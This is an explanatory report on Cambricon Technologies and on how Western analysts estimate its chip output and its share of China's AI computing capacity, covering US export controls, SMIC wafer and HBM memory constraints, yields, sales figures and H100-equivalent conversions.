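# How Western analysts assess Cambricon and China's AI computing capacity

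## Cambricon, its exposure to US export controls, and who assesses it

Cambricon Technologies is a Beijing company that designs artificial intelligence (AI) chips. It grew out of a project that began in 2008 at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where the brothers Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi worked on a processor specialised for deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. The project became a company in March 2016. Chen Tianshi still runs it, but his brother soon returned to academic work. Its main early customer was Huawei, which licensed Cambricon's processor designs for its phone chips and then switched to designs from its own subsidiary, HiSilicon. Cambricon focused on data-centre chips instead. It listed in Shanghai in July 2020 and made a loss every year up to and including 2024.

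Its finances have since turned around. Revenue was 1.18 billion yuan in 2024. In the first half of 2026 it was 6 billion yuan (about $890 million), more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Li (2026), in *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges*. The company had by then been profitable for seven consecutive quarters. Peddie (2026), in *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*, puts its profit for the first nine months of 2026 above 3.7 billion yuan.

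Li thinks the question of whether Cambricon can make money is largely settled. How many chips the company can get made is still unclear, and since it owns no factory, that depends on its suppliers and on the governments that restrict them. American and European researchers usually study Cambricon as part of assessing how much AI computing power China can produce for itself.

### How an AI chip gets made

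Cambricon is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips and pays a factory, called a foundry, to make them. The foundry prints many copies of the design onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, which is then cut into pieces called dies. Some dies are faulty, and the yield is the share that work well enough to use. If 30 of the 60 dies on a wafer work, the yield is 50%, and each good die costs twice what it would if every die worked. Anyone estimating how many chips a company can sell needs to know the yield as well as the number of wafers.

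Foundries label their manufacturing processes in nanometres. The number once matched the size of the parts on the chip, but Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, advise reading it as a generation name, like 4G or 5G. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, and so, with some caveats, a more capable chip.

A packaging plant mounts one or more working dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which keeps a model's data close to the processor and feeds it in quickly. Nvidia's H100, the American chip that analysts often use for comparison, has five or six of these stacks around a single processor die. The finished package goes onto a device called an AI accelerator (many writers use "AI chip" for both), and a server typically holds four to eight accelerators.

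Buyers use accelerators for training or inference. Training builds a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting it along the way. Grunewald and Phenicie cite a figure of about 25,000 AI chips for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer a question.

### The December 2022 listing

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry, made Cambricon's early data-centre chips. It made the MLU270 of 2019 on a 16-nanometre process and the Siyuan 290 of 2021, which has 32 gigabytes of HBM, on a 7-nanometre process, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025). Cambricon also relied on American suppliers for chip design. It licensed the technology that moves data around its chips from Arteris, a Silicon Valley firm, according to a 2017 press report cited in *China's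 Bid To Lead Artificial Intelligence Chip Development within the Decade* (Gullett and Bleykhman, 2020).

The United States restricted this arrangement twice in 2022. In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule that applied to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China generally. In December, the agency restricted Cambricon by name.

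The United States restricts exports to Cambricon through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) took effect on 16 December and added 36 organisations. They include Cambricon's parent company, nine other Cambricon companies in places from Shanghai to Hong Kong, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. The agency said that these and other organisations, 21 in all, had obtained, or tried to obtain, American goods and technology to help modernise China's armed forces. It added that the 21 belong to, or have close ties with, government bodies that support the Chinese military. It published no evidence about Cambricon in particular, so an outsider cannot check how strong the case against the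 company was.

The entry requires a licence for every item covered by the US export regulations, including software and technical know-how, and officials refuse applications by default. It restricts Cambricon's supplies but does not stop the company from designing chips or selling them to Chinese customers.

A plain listing would still leave gaps for goods made abroad. To narrow them, the agency gave Cambricon a "footnote 4" designation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set out what that adds. A product made outside the United States comes under American control if it meets two conditions:

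- it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is;
- the maker knows that the product will go into something a footnote 4 company makes, buys or orders, or that such a company is a party to the deal.

Advanced foundries all use American equipment, so a TSMC wafer for Cambricon meets both conditions, and Cambricon's Entity List entry therefore reaches foreign foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to "severely restrict" what the 21 organisations could obtain from factories abroad, according to the accompanying press release, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). The provision was still in the regulations in October 2026, according to a column by the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026).

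Taking Cambricon off the list would not by itself allow TSMC to make Cambricon's best chips again. A separate paragraph of the same regulation covers advanced AI chips for any company headquartered in China, whether or not it is on the list, including chips the company designed itself and wants a foundry to produce.

The footnote 4 rule also contains no exception for plants inside China. Read literally, it covers SMIC, China's leading foundry, whenever SMIC uses American-derived equipment to make Cambricon's wafers. Yet TrendForce estimates that SMIC has made Cambricon's current flagship, the Siyuan 590, in volume since the third quarter of 2024. The likeliest explanation is that Washington has less leverage over SMIC, which already works under US restrictions, than over TSMC, which depends on American customers and suppliers and has a great deal to lose by defying Washington.

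### Controls on Cambricon's suppliers

Those restrictions on SMIC predate Cambricon's listing. In September 2020 the Commerce Department began requiring American firms to obtain licences before exporting technology to SMIC, saying that SMIC's purchases might end up in military use. The October 2022 rule then limited exports of chipmaking equipment to China as a whole, and Japan and the Netherlands, which dominate parts of that market, announced their own controls in May and June 2023. Although these measures do not name Cambricon, they affect how many wafers it can buy.

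The Siyuan 590 uses SMIC's N+2, a 7-nanometre-generation process. Grunewald and Phenicie date N+2's volume production to 2023, five years after TSMC's equivalent. TrendForce judges that it is still the most advanced Chinese process with dependable output, so Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Huawei's HiSilicon all make their high-end chips on the same lines. SMIC can add little capacity because it struggles to import critical machines and spare parts, and the switch to Chinese-made tools has made its lines less stable. Cambricon has lost a foundry whose capacity it could simply buy, and now has to compete with Huawei for space at SMIC.

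China is also short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Washington restricts exports of it to China, and Chinese firms are only starting to make their own. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese producer makes HBM in volume yet. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT, the country's leading memory maker, is producing small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type. The two reports are consistent, because China has shown that it can make HBM but the supply is still small.

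In September 2026, two unnamed sources told Reuters that Cambricon had raised the indicated price of its next chip, the 690, by 20% to 30% in two months as the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) soared, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50%. But Huawei now ships HBM under its own name, from a source it has not identified, while Cambricon has no memory business.

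### Early assessments

Western analysts began writing about Chinese AI chips when Cambricon could still have its chips made by TSMC, and they gave the company little space. Gregory Allen wrote CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) after four trips to China in the second half of 2018, during which he met officials, military researchers and company executives. He names Cambricon twice. He first says that it and another start-up, Horizon Robotics, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars at multibillion-dollar valuations. Then, in an endnote on a Huawei phone processor, he writes that Cambricon "reportedly helped with the design of the deep learning accelerator element", which qualifies his statement in the main text that Huawei designed that element in-house.

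Neither remark assesses Cambricon's chips, but Allen's broader argument bears on the company. He thought China's prospects were better in AI chips than in semiconductors generally, because a specialised chip can beat a general-purpose one even when it is made on an older process. His example was Google's first AI chip, which was made on a 28-nanometre process that was by then widely available in China. Google said the chip ran AI work 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary graphics processors. Allen also thought China was weak in access to the most advanced chipmaking equipment and to people who knew how to use it, and Cambricon now depends on a foundry that is short of that equipment.

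Gullett and Bleykhman wrote the fullest of the early accounts for the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in October 2020. They used only open sources: company websites, data sheets, news reports and journals. They list Cambricon with AMD, Intel and Nvidia among the world's leaders in chip design, but say its 2019 cloud chip, the MLU270, "does not appear to be as commercially popular as its competitors", without giving sales figures. The only performance figure they give for the chip is 128 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers, against 260 trillion for Baidu's Kunlun, and they warn that data sheets for cloud chips tend to be short and vague. They also describe Cambricon as "state-owned", though "partly state-owned" is more accurate, since its early backers included Alibaba and Lenovo.

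Their findings on manufacturing have proved more accurate. None of the AI chips they examined came from a foundry in China, and SMIC was two generations behind TSMC and Samsung. They also thought Chinese chip firms lacked the customers to pay for catching up, which fairly described Cambricon in 2020 but no longer does.

For SMIC's limits, analysts drew on CSET's *AI Chips*, an April 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It found that SMIC could make only limited volumes at 14 nanometres and relied on imported American, Dutch and Japanese machines. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* traced how Washington was tightening controls on Huawei and SMIC. CSET's later study *Silicon Twist* examined the buyers, using 24 public contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. CSET calls this a "limited"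 view of how the army gets its AI chips, and doubted that either a crackdown on military suppliers or a nationwide embargo would work well. All three works cover China's chip industry or its army as a whole, so they provide more evidence about the conditions Cambricon operates in than about the company itself.

### Who the assessors are

CSET employs researchers who read Chinese-language documents such as procurement notices. It started in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds work on the risks of advanced AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are Washington think tanks that work mainly on defence and foreign policy. Both take money from companies, governments and foundations. Their analysts combine public documents with interviews. Individual authors make their own judgements, and CNAS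 states that it takes no institutional positions. Huawei tends to get most of the attention, as in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is a membership organisation and think tank in New York whose fellows also use published figures to argue for policies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), in Washington, studies technology policy with a focus on American competitiveness. Its donors include technology companies, some of which lose sales when the US tightens export controls. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), in Berlin, was founded by a private German foundation and works largely from Chinese policy documents and company material.

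Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis produce more of the quantitative estimates. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group with Open Philanthropy among its main funders, compiles public data on chips and AI models and publishes its methods along with its estimates. SemiAnalysis is a business that sells research to investors and to chip and cloud companies, and it bases its production figures partly on supply-chain contacts. These contacts can give it figures nobody else has, but outsiders cannot check these sources, and some of its customers have a financial stake in its findings. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, is in much the same position.

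## Estimating what Cambricon's chips can do and how many it can get made

### The chips beside Nvidia's

Cambricon publishes little about the chips that earn most of its money. Its annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告* (寒武纪 [Cambricon], 2026), lists the Siyuan 100, 270, 290 and 370 as its large data-centre chips but omits the 590 and 690. Analysts therefore rely on market estimates and leaks, and they rarely explain where their numbers came from.

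Liao (2026), in *Inside Cambricon's AI workload Test*, reports a common market view that the 590 delivers 80% to 90% of the effective performance of Nvidia's 2020 A100, at about a third of the price of a comparable Nvidia product. TrendForce instead compares the 590 with Cambricon's own Siyuan 290, and estimates a gain of only 15% to 20% from better memory and extra computing units. Neither source specifies a test or workload, so it is hard to tell whether the two estimates agree.

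Liao gives more detail on the 690 and says its speed and memory are both more than double the 590's. Speed here means the peak rate of arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, a standard format in AI work. The table compares those figures with Nvidia's published ones.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Siyuan 590 | roughly 350 or less (implied) | under 98 GB (implied) |
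| Siyuan 690 | over 700 (reported) | 196 GB (reported) |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 GB |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 GB |

On these figures, the 690 has about 71% of an H100's speed and more than twice its memory. That speed is short of the 80% to 85% that Liao describes as the market's usual target for the 690. The H100 first shipped in 2022 and is now two generations old.

Some of the 690 figures look slightly off. HBM3 stacks generally hold 16 or 24 gigabytes, so the total should be 192, not 196. Liao also puts the links between chips at more than 890 gigabits a second, about an eighth of the 900 gigabytes a second that Epoch AI lists for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If "gigabits" is a mistake for "gigabytes", the two speeds are nearly equal. Liao gives no memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads from its memory) for either Siyuan chip. This is a serious omission because a model generating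 an answer repeatedly reads its stored parameters, and bandwidth often limits it more than arithmetic does.

It is also unclear when the 690 went into production. Liao writes that it reached large-scale production in early 2026. According to TrendForce, the chip was still in testing in December 2025, and mass production might slip to the second half of 2026. Later evidence supports TrendForce's account, because Peddie wrote in November 2026 that analysts expected testing of the new chip to support fourth-quarter sales. The chairman, Chen Tianshi, declined to give shipment figures for the 690 at the October results briefing, according to 可杨's report for China's National Business Daily, *明年芯片出货超100万颗？* (2026).

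### Software and customers

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, but Cambricon's chips use a different instruction set and software. Cambricon says its software supports PyTorch and TensorFlow, the common tools for building models, and that this greatly reduces the cost of moving existing code. Liao is more cautious. Cambricon and its rivals often advertise "Day 0" support, meaning that a new model runs on their chips the day it comes out. Running a model in production for months also requires software that covers every operation the model uses, stays stable and helps engineers find faults. Each customer has to do much of the work of moving to the new chips.

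Software can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis measurement in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as much text per second with one serving program as with another. Cambricon spent 357 million yuan on its basic software in 2025, compared with 617 million on data-centre chips.

Liao sees the whole design as a bet that AI models will keep using the transformer, their present basic architecture. Cambricon leaves out graphics functions and uses the silicon for AI arithmetic, the kind of specialisation Allen had in mind. If models move away from the transformer, Cambricon would have to rework years of software.

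Cambricon markets its chips for training and inference. Liao judges the 590 good enough for inference and some training. According to *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* in Tom's Hardware, Chinese chips are generally weaker at training, and Beijing had to roll back demands that companies use them for training.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, probably uses Cambricon's chips mainly for inference. Liao treats its reported orders as Cambricon's entry into ByteDance's inference systems, but notes that Cambricon has not confirmed any of the rumours about its customers. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that ByteDance had trained its Seed models on an American cloud.

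Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that ByteDance accounts for more than half of Cambricon's orders, and Peddie cites a Caixin report that ByteDance ordered about 200,000 Siyuan 590s in advance. Yet Cambricon's largest customer in 2025 accounted for only 26% of sales. These claims can both be true if most of the order was still undelivered, or if ByteDance buys through several server makers. ByteDance is also designing its own AI chips, so it may need Cambricon less in a few years.

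### How many chips Cambricon sold in 2025

When Bloomberg reported Cambricon's expansion plans in December 2025, the usual baseline was 142,000 chips for that year, a figure Tom's Hardware attributes to Goldman Sachs. The market-research firm IDC later produced a lower number. It counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, 1.65 million of them from Chinese designers. Liao puts Cambricon's share at 2.9% of all cards and 7% of the Chinese-designed ones, and both give about 116,000 cards. That was level with Baidu's Kunlunxin and behind Alibaba's T-Head (265,000) and Huawei (812,000).

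Cambricon's own count supports IDC's figure. The company made 127,673 chips and boards in 2025 and sold 117,436, so Goldman's forecast was about 20% too high. These totals cover all its products, including small chips for use outside data centres, but the small chips brought in only 3.4 million yuan of its 6.5 billion yuan revenue.

Cambricon's annual report also shows 857,057 chips and boards in stock, seven times as many as it sold that year. These are probably old or very small chips, and almost certainly not AI accelerators waiting for buyers. The stock barely grew during the year, and Cambricon valued all its finished goods at 353 million yuan at the end of 2025. That is about 400 yuan ($60) apiece, while a data-centre chip sold for about 55,000 yuan on average.

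### The 2026 plan and the 20% yield

Bloomberg's sources said Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, up to 300,000 of them Siyuan 590s and 690s. They did not say which models the rest would be. The target was more than four times the number Cambricon sold in 2025.

Cambricon rejected the reports the same day. It called the information about its products, customers, supply and capacity misleading and false, according to Wallstreetcn's *Reports indicate that the production of AI chips is expected to double* (2025), but offered no figures of its own. Many later accounts, including Peddie's, still describe 500,000 as Cambricon's target, but it is safer to treat the figure as a leak that the company disputes.

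Bloomberg also reported a yield of about 20% for Cambricon's largest dies. TrendForce uses the same figure for SMIC's newer N+3 and N+4 processes, but a higher one for N+2, the process used for the 590. Both could be right, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work, the same defect density leaves only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The same method gives 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres.

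Yield determines how many wafers Cambricon has to buy to reach a given number of deliveries. Some readers use the yield to cut the delivery target to 100,000 chips, but this counts the faulty dies twice, because delivered chips have already passed their tests.

### Whether SMIC has enough wafers

The following is a rough calculation, not an analyst's estimate. Cambricon's die sizes are not public, so the calculation uses Epoch AI's figure of 665 square millimetres for each die in Huawei's Ascend 910C.

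- A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of that size, and at a 20% yield 16 of them work.
- If each chip needs one die, 300,000 chips take 18,750 wafers a year, or about 1,600 a month.
- If all 300,000 were 690s, which have two dies each, they would take about 3,100 wafers a month.

Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. Cambricon would need 3% to 5% of the 2026 capacity. Even if its dies were 850 square millimetres, about the largest that chipmakers can print, and a further fifth were lost in packaging, it would need about 9%.

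TrendForce warns that a shortage of N+2 capacity could sharply limit Cambricon's expansion, and such a shortage is plausible even though Cambricon's own needs are modest. The 60,000 wafers cover every advanced chip SMIC makes for all its customers, and in 2025 SMIC gave Huawei's AI chips a fairly small share because phone processors were better business. 数独社's *寒武纪，把家底押给2027* (2026), a Chinese business commentary, cites an industry estimate that SMIC can make about 2.6 million AI chips on N+2 in 2026, while Chinese buyers want 4.2 million. By the arithmetic above, 4.2 million chips would take 22,000 to 44,000 wafers a month, not counting phone chips.

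In the same estimate, Huawei gets about 43% of the supply and Cambricon gets 11%, or roughly 290,000 chips, close to Bloomberg's 300,000. 数独社 also says Cambricon wants 30,000 wafers a month from one SMIC subsidiary. That is hard to believe, since it is half of SMIC's forecast capacity and about ten times what 300,000 dual-die chips need.

How many chips Cambricon can get made depends on how SMIC divides its production lines among customers. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to move production into its own factories, which would free capacity at SMIC for Cambricon.

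### Whether there is enough memory

Memory looks like the tighter limit. In modelling Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the HBM made by CXMT and all of that made by XMC, a smaller producer whose output it sets at a tenth of CXMT's. That would be enough for about 240,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each, and would leave a quarter of CXMT's HBM for all other buyers, including Cambricon.

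The same inputs also give a rough estimate of the memory left for other Chinese designers. Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output, plus an amount from XMC equal to another 10%, which is enough for 240,000 chips. The 25% that CXMT sells to others would then be enough for about 70,000 chips of the same kind (240,000 × 25/85), shared among Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren and all other Chinese designers. A 690 has about twice as much memory, so the same supply would cover only about 35,000 of them.

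Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its planned HBM capacity for 2026 only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. These two timing assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without them, the remainder would be about 280,000 chips.

Cambricon may also have stockpiled older memory. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks before US restrictions took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. The remaining 20% would supply around 430,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each, although its owners have been using it up since. Most of Samsung's share of the stockpile is HBM2E, a generation before the HBM3 reported for the 690, so it is more likely to be useful for the 590. 数独社 reports that Cambricon and others are still testing CXMT's newer HBM3E and that it could reach commercial products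 in 2027 at the earliest.

Analysts disagree about how good China is at chip packaging. Tom's Hardware thinks China has no methods comparable to those Nvidia uses and counts this as another limit on Cambricon. Epoch AI calls packaging a Chinese strength, built over decades of assembling chips for foreign companies, though it expects yields to fall as packages get larger.

### How an earlier memory forecast has held up

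In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that a shortage of HBM would reduce Huawei's output from 805,000 AI chips in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026, unless it obtained more foreign memory. They thought SMIC could make enough dies for more than 5 million. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory instead of HBM;
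- 430,000 older 910Cs, using HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025;
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM;
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM smuggled in during 2026.

Patel and colleagues were nearly right about Chinese-made HBM, which they expected to supply 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Their total was too low mainly because Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, around memory it could get. They had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei uses it more narrowly, for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, where bandwidth matters less. Patel and colleagues also expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch's figure is still an estimate, and Epoch calls the smuggling component highly speculative.

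A memory shortage therefore does not set a fixed limit for a company that can redesign its chips. Cambricon does not appear to have done so yet. The 690 reportedly uses HBM3, and its indicated price has risen with the cost of HBM.

### What Cambricon's 2026 results suggest

Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 9.53 billion yuan, 107% more than a year earlier, while the leaked plan for the year was to more than triple the number of chips. Revenue grew about 160% in the first quarter, 76% in the second and 104% in the third. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026), citing Caixin, links the second-quarter slowdown to supply constraints and competition.

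Revenue is an imperfect guide to the number of chips sold because prices change. At 2025's average price of about 55,000 yuan a chip, nine months of revenue would represent about 173,000 chips. To be on course for 500,000 in a year, Cambricon would have had to sell about 375,000 in those nine months, at an average of only 25,000 yuan each.

Price cuts on that scale are unlikely because Cambricon's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from 55% in 2025 to 59% in the third quarter of 2026. A change in product mix is more plausible, since the 200,000 unidentified chips in the plan might be cheap ones that add little revenue. But 300,000 flagship chips at the 2025 average price would alone bring in 16.5 billion yuan, more than the 13.5 billion that 可杨 reports as the company's revenue target for all of 2026. If buyers are moving to the 690, which Liao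 prices at about 135,000 yuan, unit sales could even have grown more slowly than revenue.

Cambricon's inventories may include production that has not yet become sales. They rose from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion at the end of September. At the end of June, raw materials and goods out with contractors for processing made up 93% of the total and finished products about 1%, so Cambricon held few unsold accelerators. 数独社 interprets the stock as wafers and unpackaged dies. If that is right, SMIC may have made many more dies for Cambricon than Cambricon's 2026 sales suggest, and the finished chips will show up in sales in 2027.

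Some of that material may never become chips. Cambricon wrote down its inventories by 502 million yuan over the nine months because older raw materials had lost value. At the October briefing, Chen would not say what the September stock consisted of. Cambricon also carries most of the risk itself. Its short-term payment notes to suppliers rose from 350 million yuan to 4.97 billion in nine months, while advance payments from customers fell from 188 million to 141 million yuan in the third quarter, according to the China Securities Journal's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026).

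Management clearly expects larger volumes later. It has set a target of at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue for 2026 to 2028, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom*. If 2026 revenue is near 13.5 billion, reaching the target would take more than 86 billion over the next two years. Phelix Lee and Carlyn Tan's *Cambricon Technologies Corp Ltd Class A Analysis* (Morningstar, December 2026) gives a lower forecast, with revenue growing by an average of 89% a year to 2028. At a steady pace, that would produce about 79 billion yuan over the three years. It also forecasts that Cambricon's share of the domestic market will peak at 17% by 2027, before Huawei and the internet companies' own chips take some of it back.

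## Adding Cambricon to estimates of China's AI training capacity

AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips in China is a poor measure of its computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a common format in AI work, by that of an Nvidia H100, then multiply by the number of chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 0.77 H100e, so 100,000 of them equal about 77,000 H100e.

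A national total can include legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-designed chips, and chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. It can describe a stock, meaning everything China holds or can use on a given date, or a flow, meaning what China adds in a year. Most published totals for China are stocks, while Cambricon's annual sales are a flow.

### ChinaTalk's count

The first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, gives one of the few totals that include Cambricon. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter, tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies own or can use.

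| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimate of legal imports is the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and disclose much about their sales to China in their filings. The estimate of rented capacity is the least certain. Zakaria produced it with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each unknown from a plausible range and adds up the results. His inputs included the possible sizes of known data centres, especially one that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and an allowance for undiscovered ones.

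The range for the total is probably too wide, because its ends match the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones. The true total would be that low or that high only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely unless their errors have a common cause.

Huawei accounts for most of the Chinese-designed supply, with about 701,000 H100e. Alibaba's T-Head follows with 70,500, and Cambricon's 170,000 chips come to about 44,000. Baidu's Kunlunxin has sold 200,000 chips, more than Cambricon, but they are slower and come to only 25,800 H100e. Cambricon accounts for about 5% of the Chinese-designed supply and 1.6% of the total.

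The estimate of 170,000 chips is plausible, since Cambricon reported selling 117,436 in 2025, which leaves about 53,000 for earlier years. The conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e) may be a little low. ChinaTalk counts the average Cambricon chip as 0.26 H100e, whereas the leaked specifications imply up to 0.35 for the Siyuan 590. At 0.35, the 170,000 chips would come to about 60,000 H100e, still only 2% of the total.

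If Cambricon delivered the 500,000 chips in its disputed plan for 2026, they would add about 130,000 H100e at ChinaTalk's average. Newer chips would raise that average. A Siyuan 690 should count for about 0.71 H100e, so 300,000 of them alone would add 213,000 H100e. Cambricon's reported revenue target for 2026 implies a smaller addition. At 2025's average price, the target of 13.5 billion yuan corresponds to about 245,000 chips, or 64,000 H100e at ChinaTalk's average.

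### How much smuggling estimates differ

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. That is 208,000 more than ChinaTalk's figure, a difference nearly five times the total capacity ChinaTalk attributes to Cambricon.

Epoch AI blended two separate estimates of chip smuggling into China. The first started with chips that indictments and news investigations allege were diverted outside China, which total almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second, based on estimates of the number of sellers on China's grey market and how much each one sells, was about 700,000. The blended figure has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows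 what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

About half of the gap between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates comes from the number of chips (466,000 against 378,000). The rest comes from the type of chip, because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which count as around 2.5 H100e each.

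ChinaTalk's figure is also sensitive to small choices. For 2024, Zakaria took a CNAS estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips and counted each as a full H100, reasoning that smugglers prefer the best chips. CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s, and Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to only 103,000 H100e. The difference of 37,000 is almost as large as Cambricon's contribution. For 2025, Zakaria's simulation first gave 240,000 H100e. He raised this to 312,000 after US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The increase of 72,000 added more to the national total than all the chips Cambricon had ever sold.

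### Counting the work instead of the chips

Nick Corvino tried the opposite approach in the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. He estimated how much computing China's AI systems need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. He and Zakaria compared their numbers only after both had finished. Corvino's calculation runs as follows:

- Inference, from chatbots to video recommendations and surveillance, keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
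- Chips installed for inference are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs 431,000 H100e of them.
- Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, that requires 128,000 H100e.
- Together these make about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million.

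The match with Zakaria's count is weak evidence because the total depends largely on the last step, which assumes a share of chips in use. If 10% of the chips were in use, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Corvino chose 20% based on conversations and commonly quoted ranges.

That step also seems to count some idle time twice. The 20% is supposed to be the share of chips in use, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. The chips in use averaged about 271,000 H100e over the year, and dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's total.

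Corvino's training figure is more informative about China's training capacity than either total. He started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for training its V3 model, added 50% because he suspects that Chinese labs under-report, and then estimated how many such runs they carry out. His result, 128,000 H100e, is less than 5% of the 2.8 million H100e total. Corvino thinks that training needs China's best chips, such as Nvidia's H800 and smuggled Blackwells. If so, most of Cambricon's 44,000 H100e probably adds to China's inference capacity.

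### China's share of the world's AI computing power

ChinaTalk puts its total at more than an eighth of the world's AI computing power, using Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e worldwide. The share works out to 14%, or about 9% without rented capacity.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for Chinese companies, just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, but it counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. The same categories in ChinaTalk's count come to 1.16 million H100e, or just under 6%. A later Epoch AI analysis, summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and finds that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The Chinese share includes chips made in China.

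These shares agree well once they cover the same things, partly because ChinaTalk took its counts of Nvidia and Huawei chips, its conversion method and its world total from Epoch AI. Any mistake in those would affect both estimates. The customs analysis is a more independent check. So is a Chinese government speech, pointed out by a ChinaTalk reader, that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) This equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 800,000 if it is for 8-bit. The 16-bit result is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million without rented capacity.

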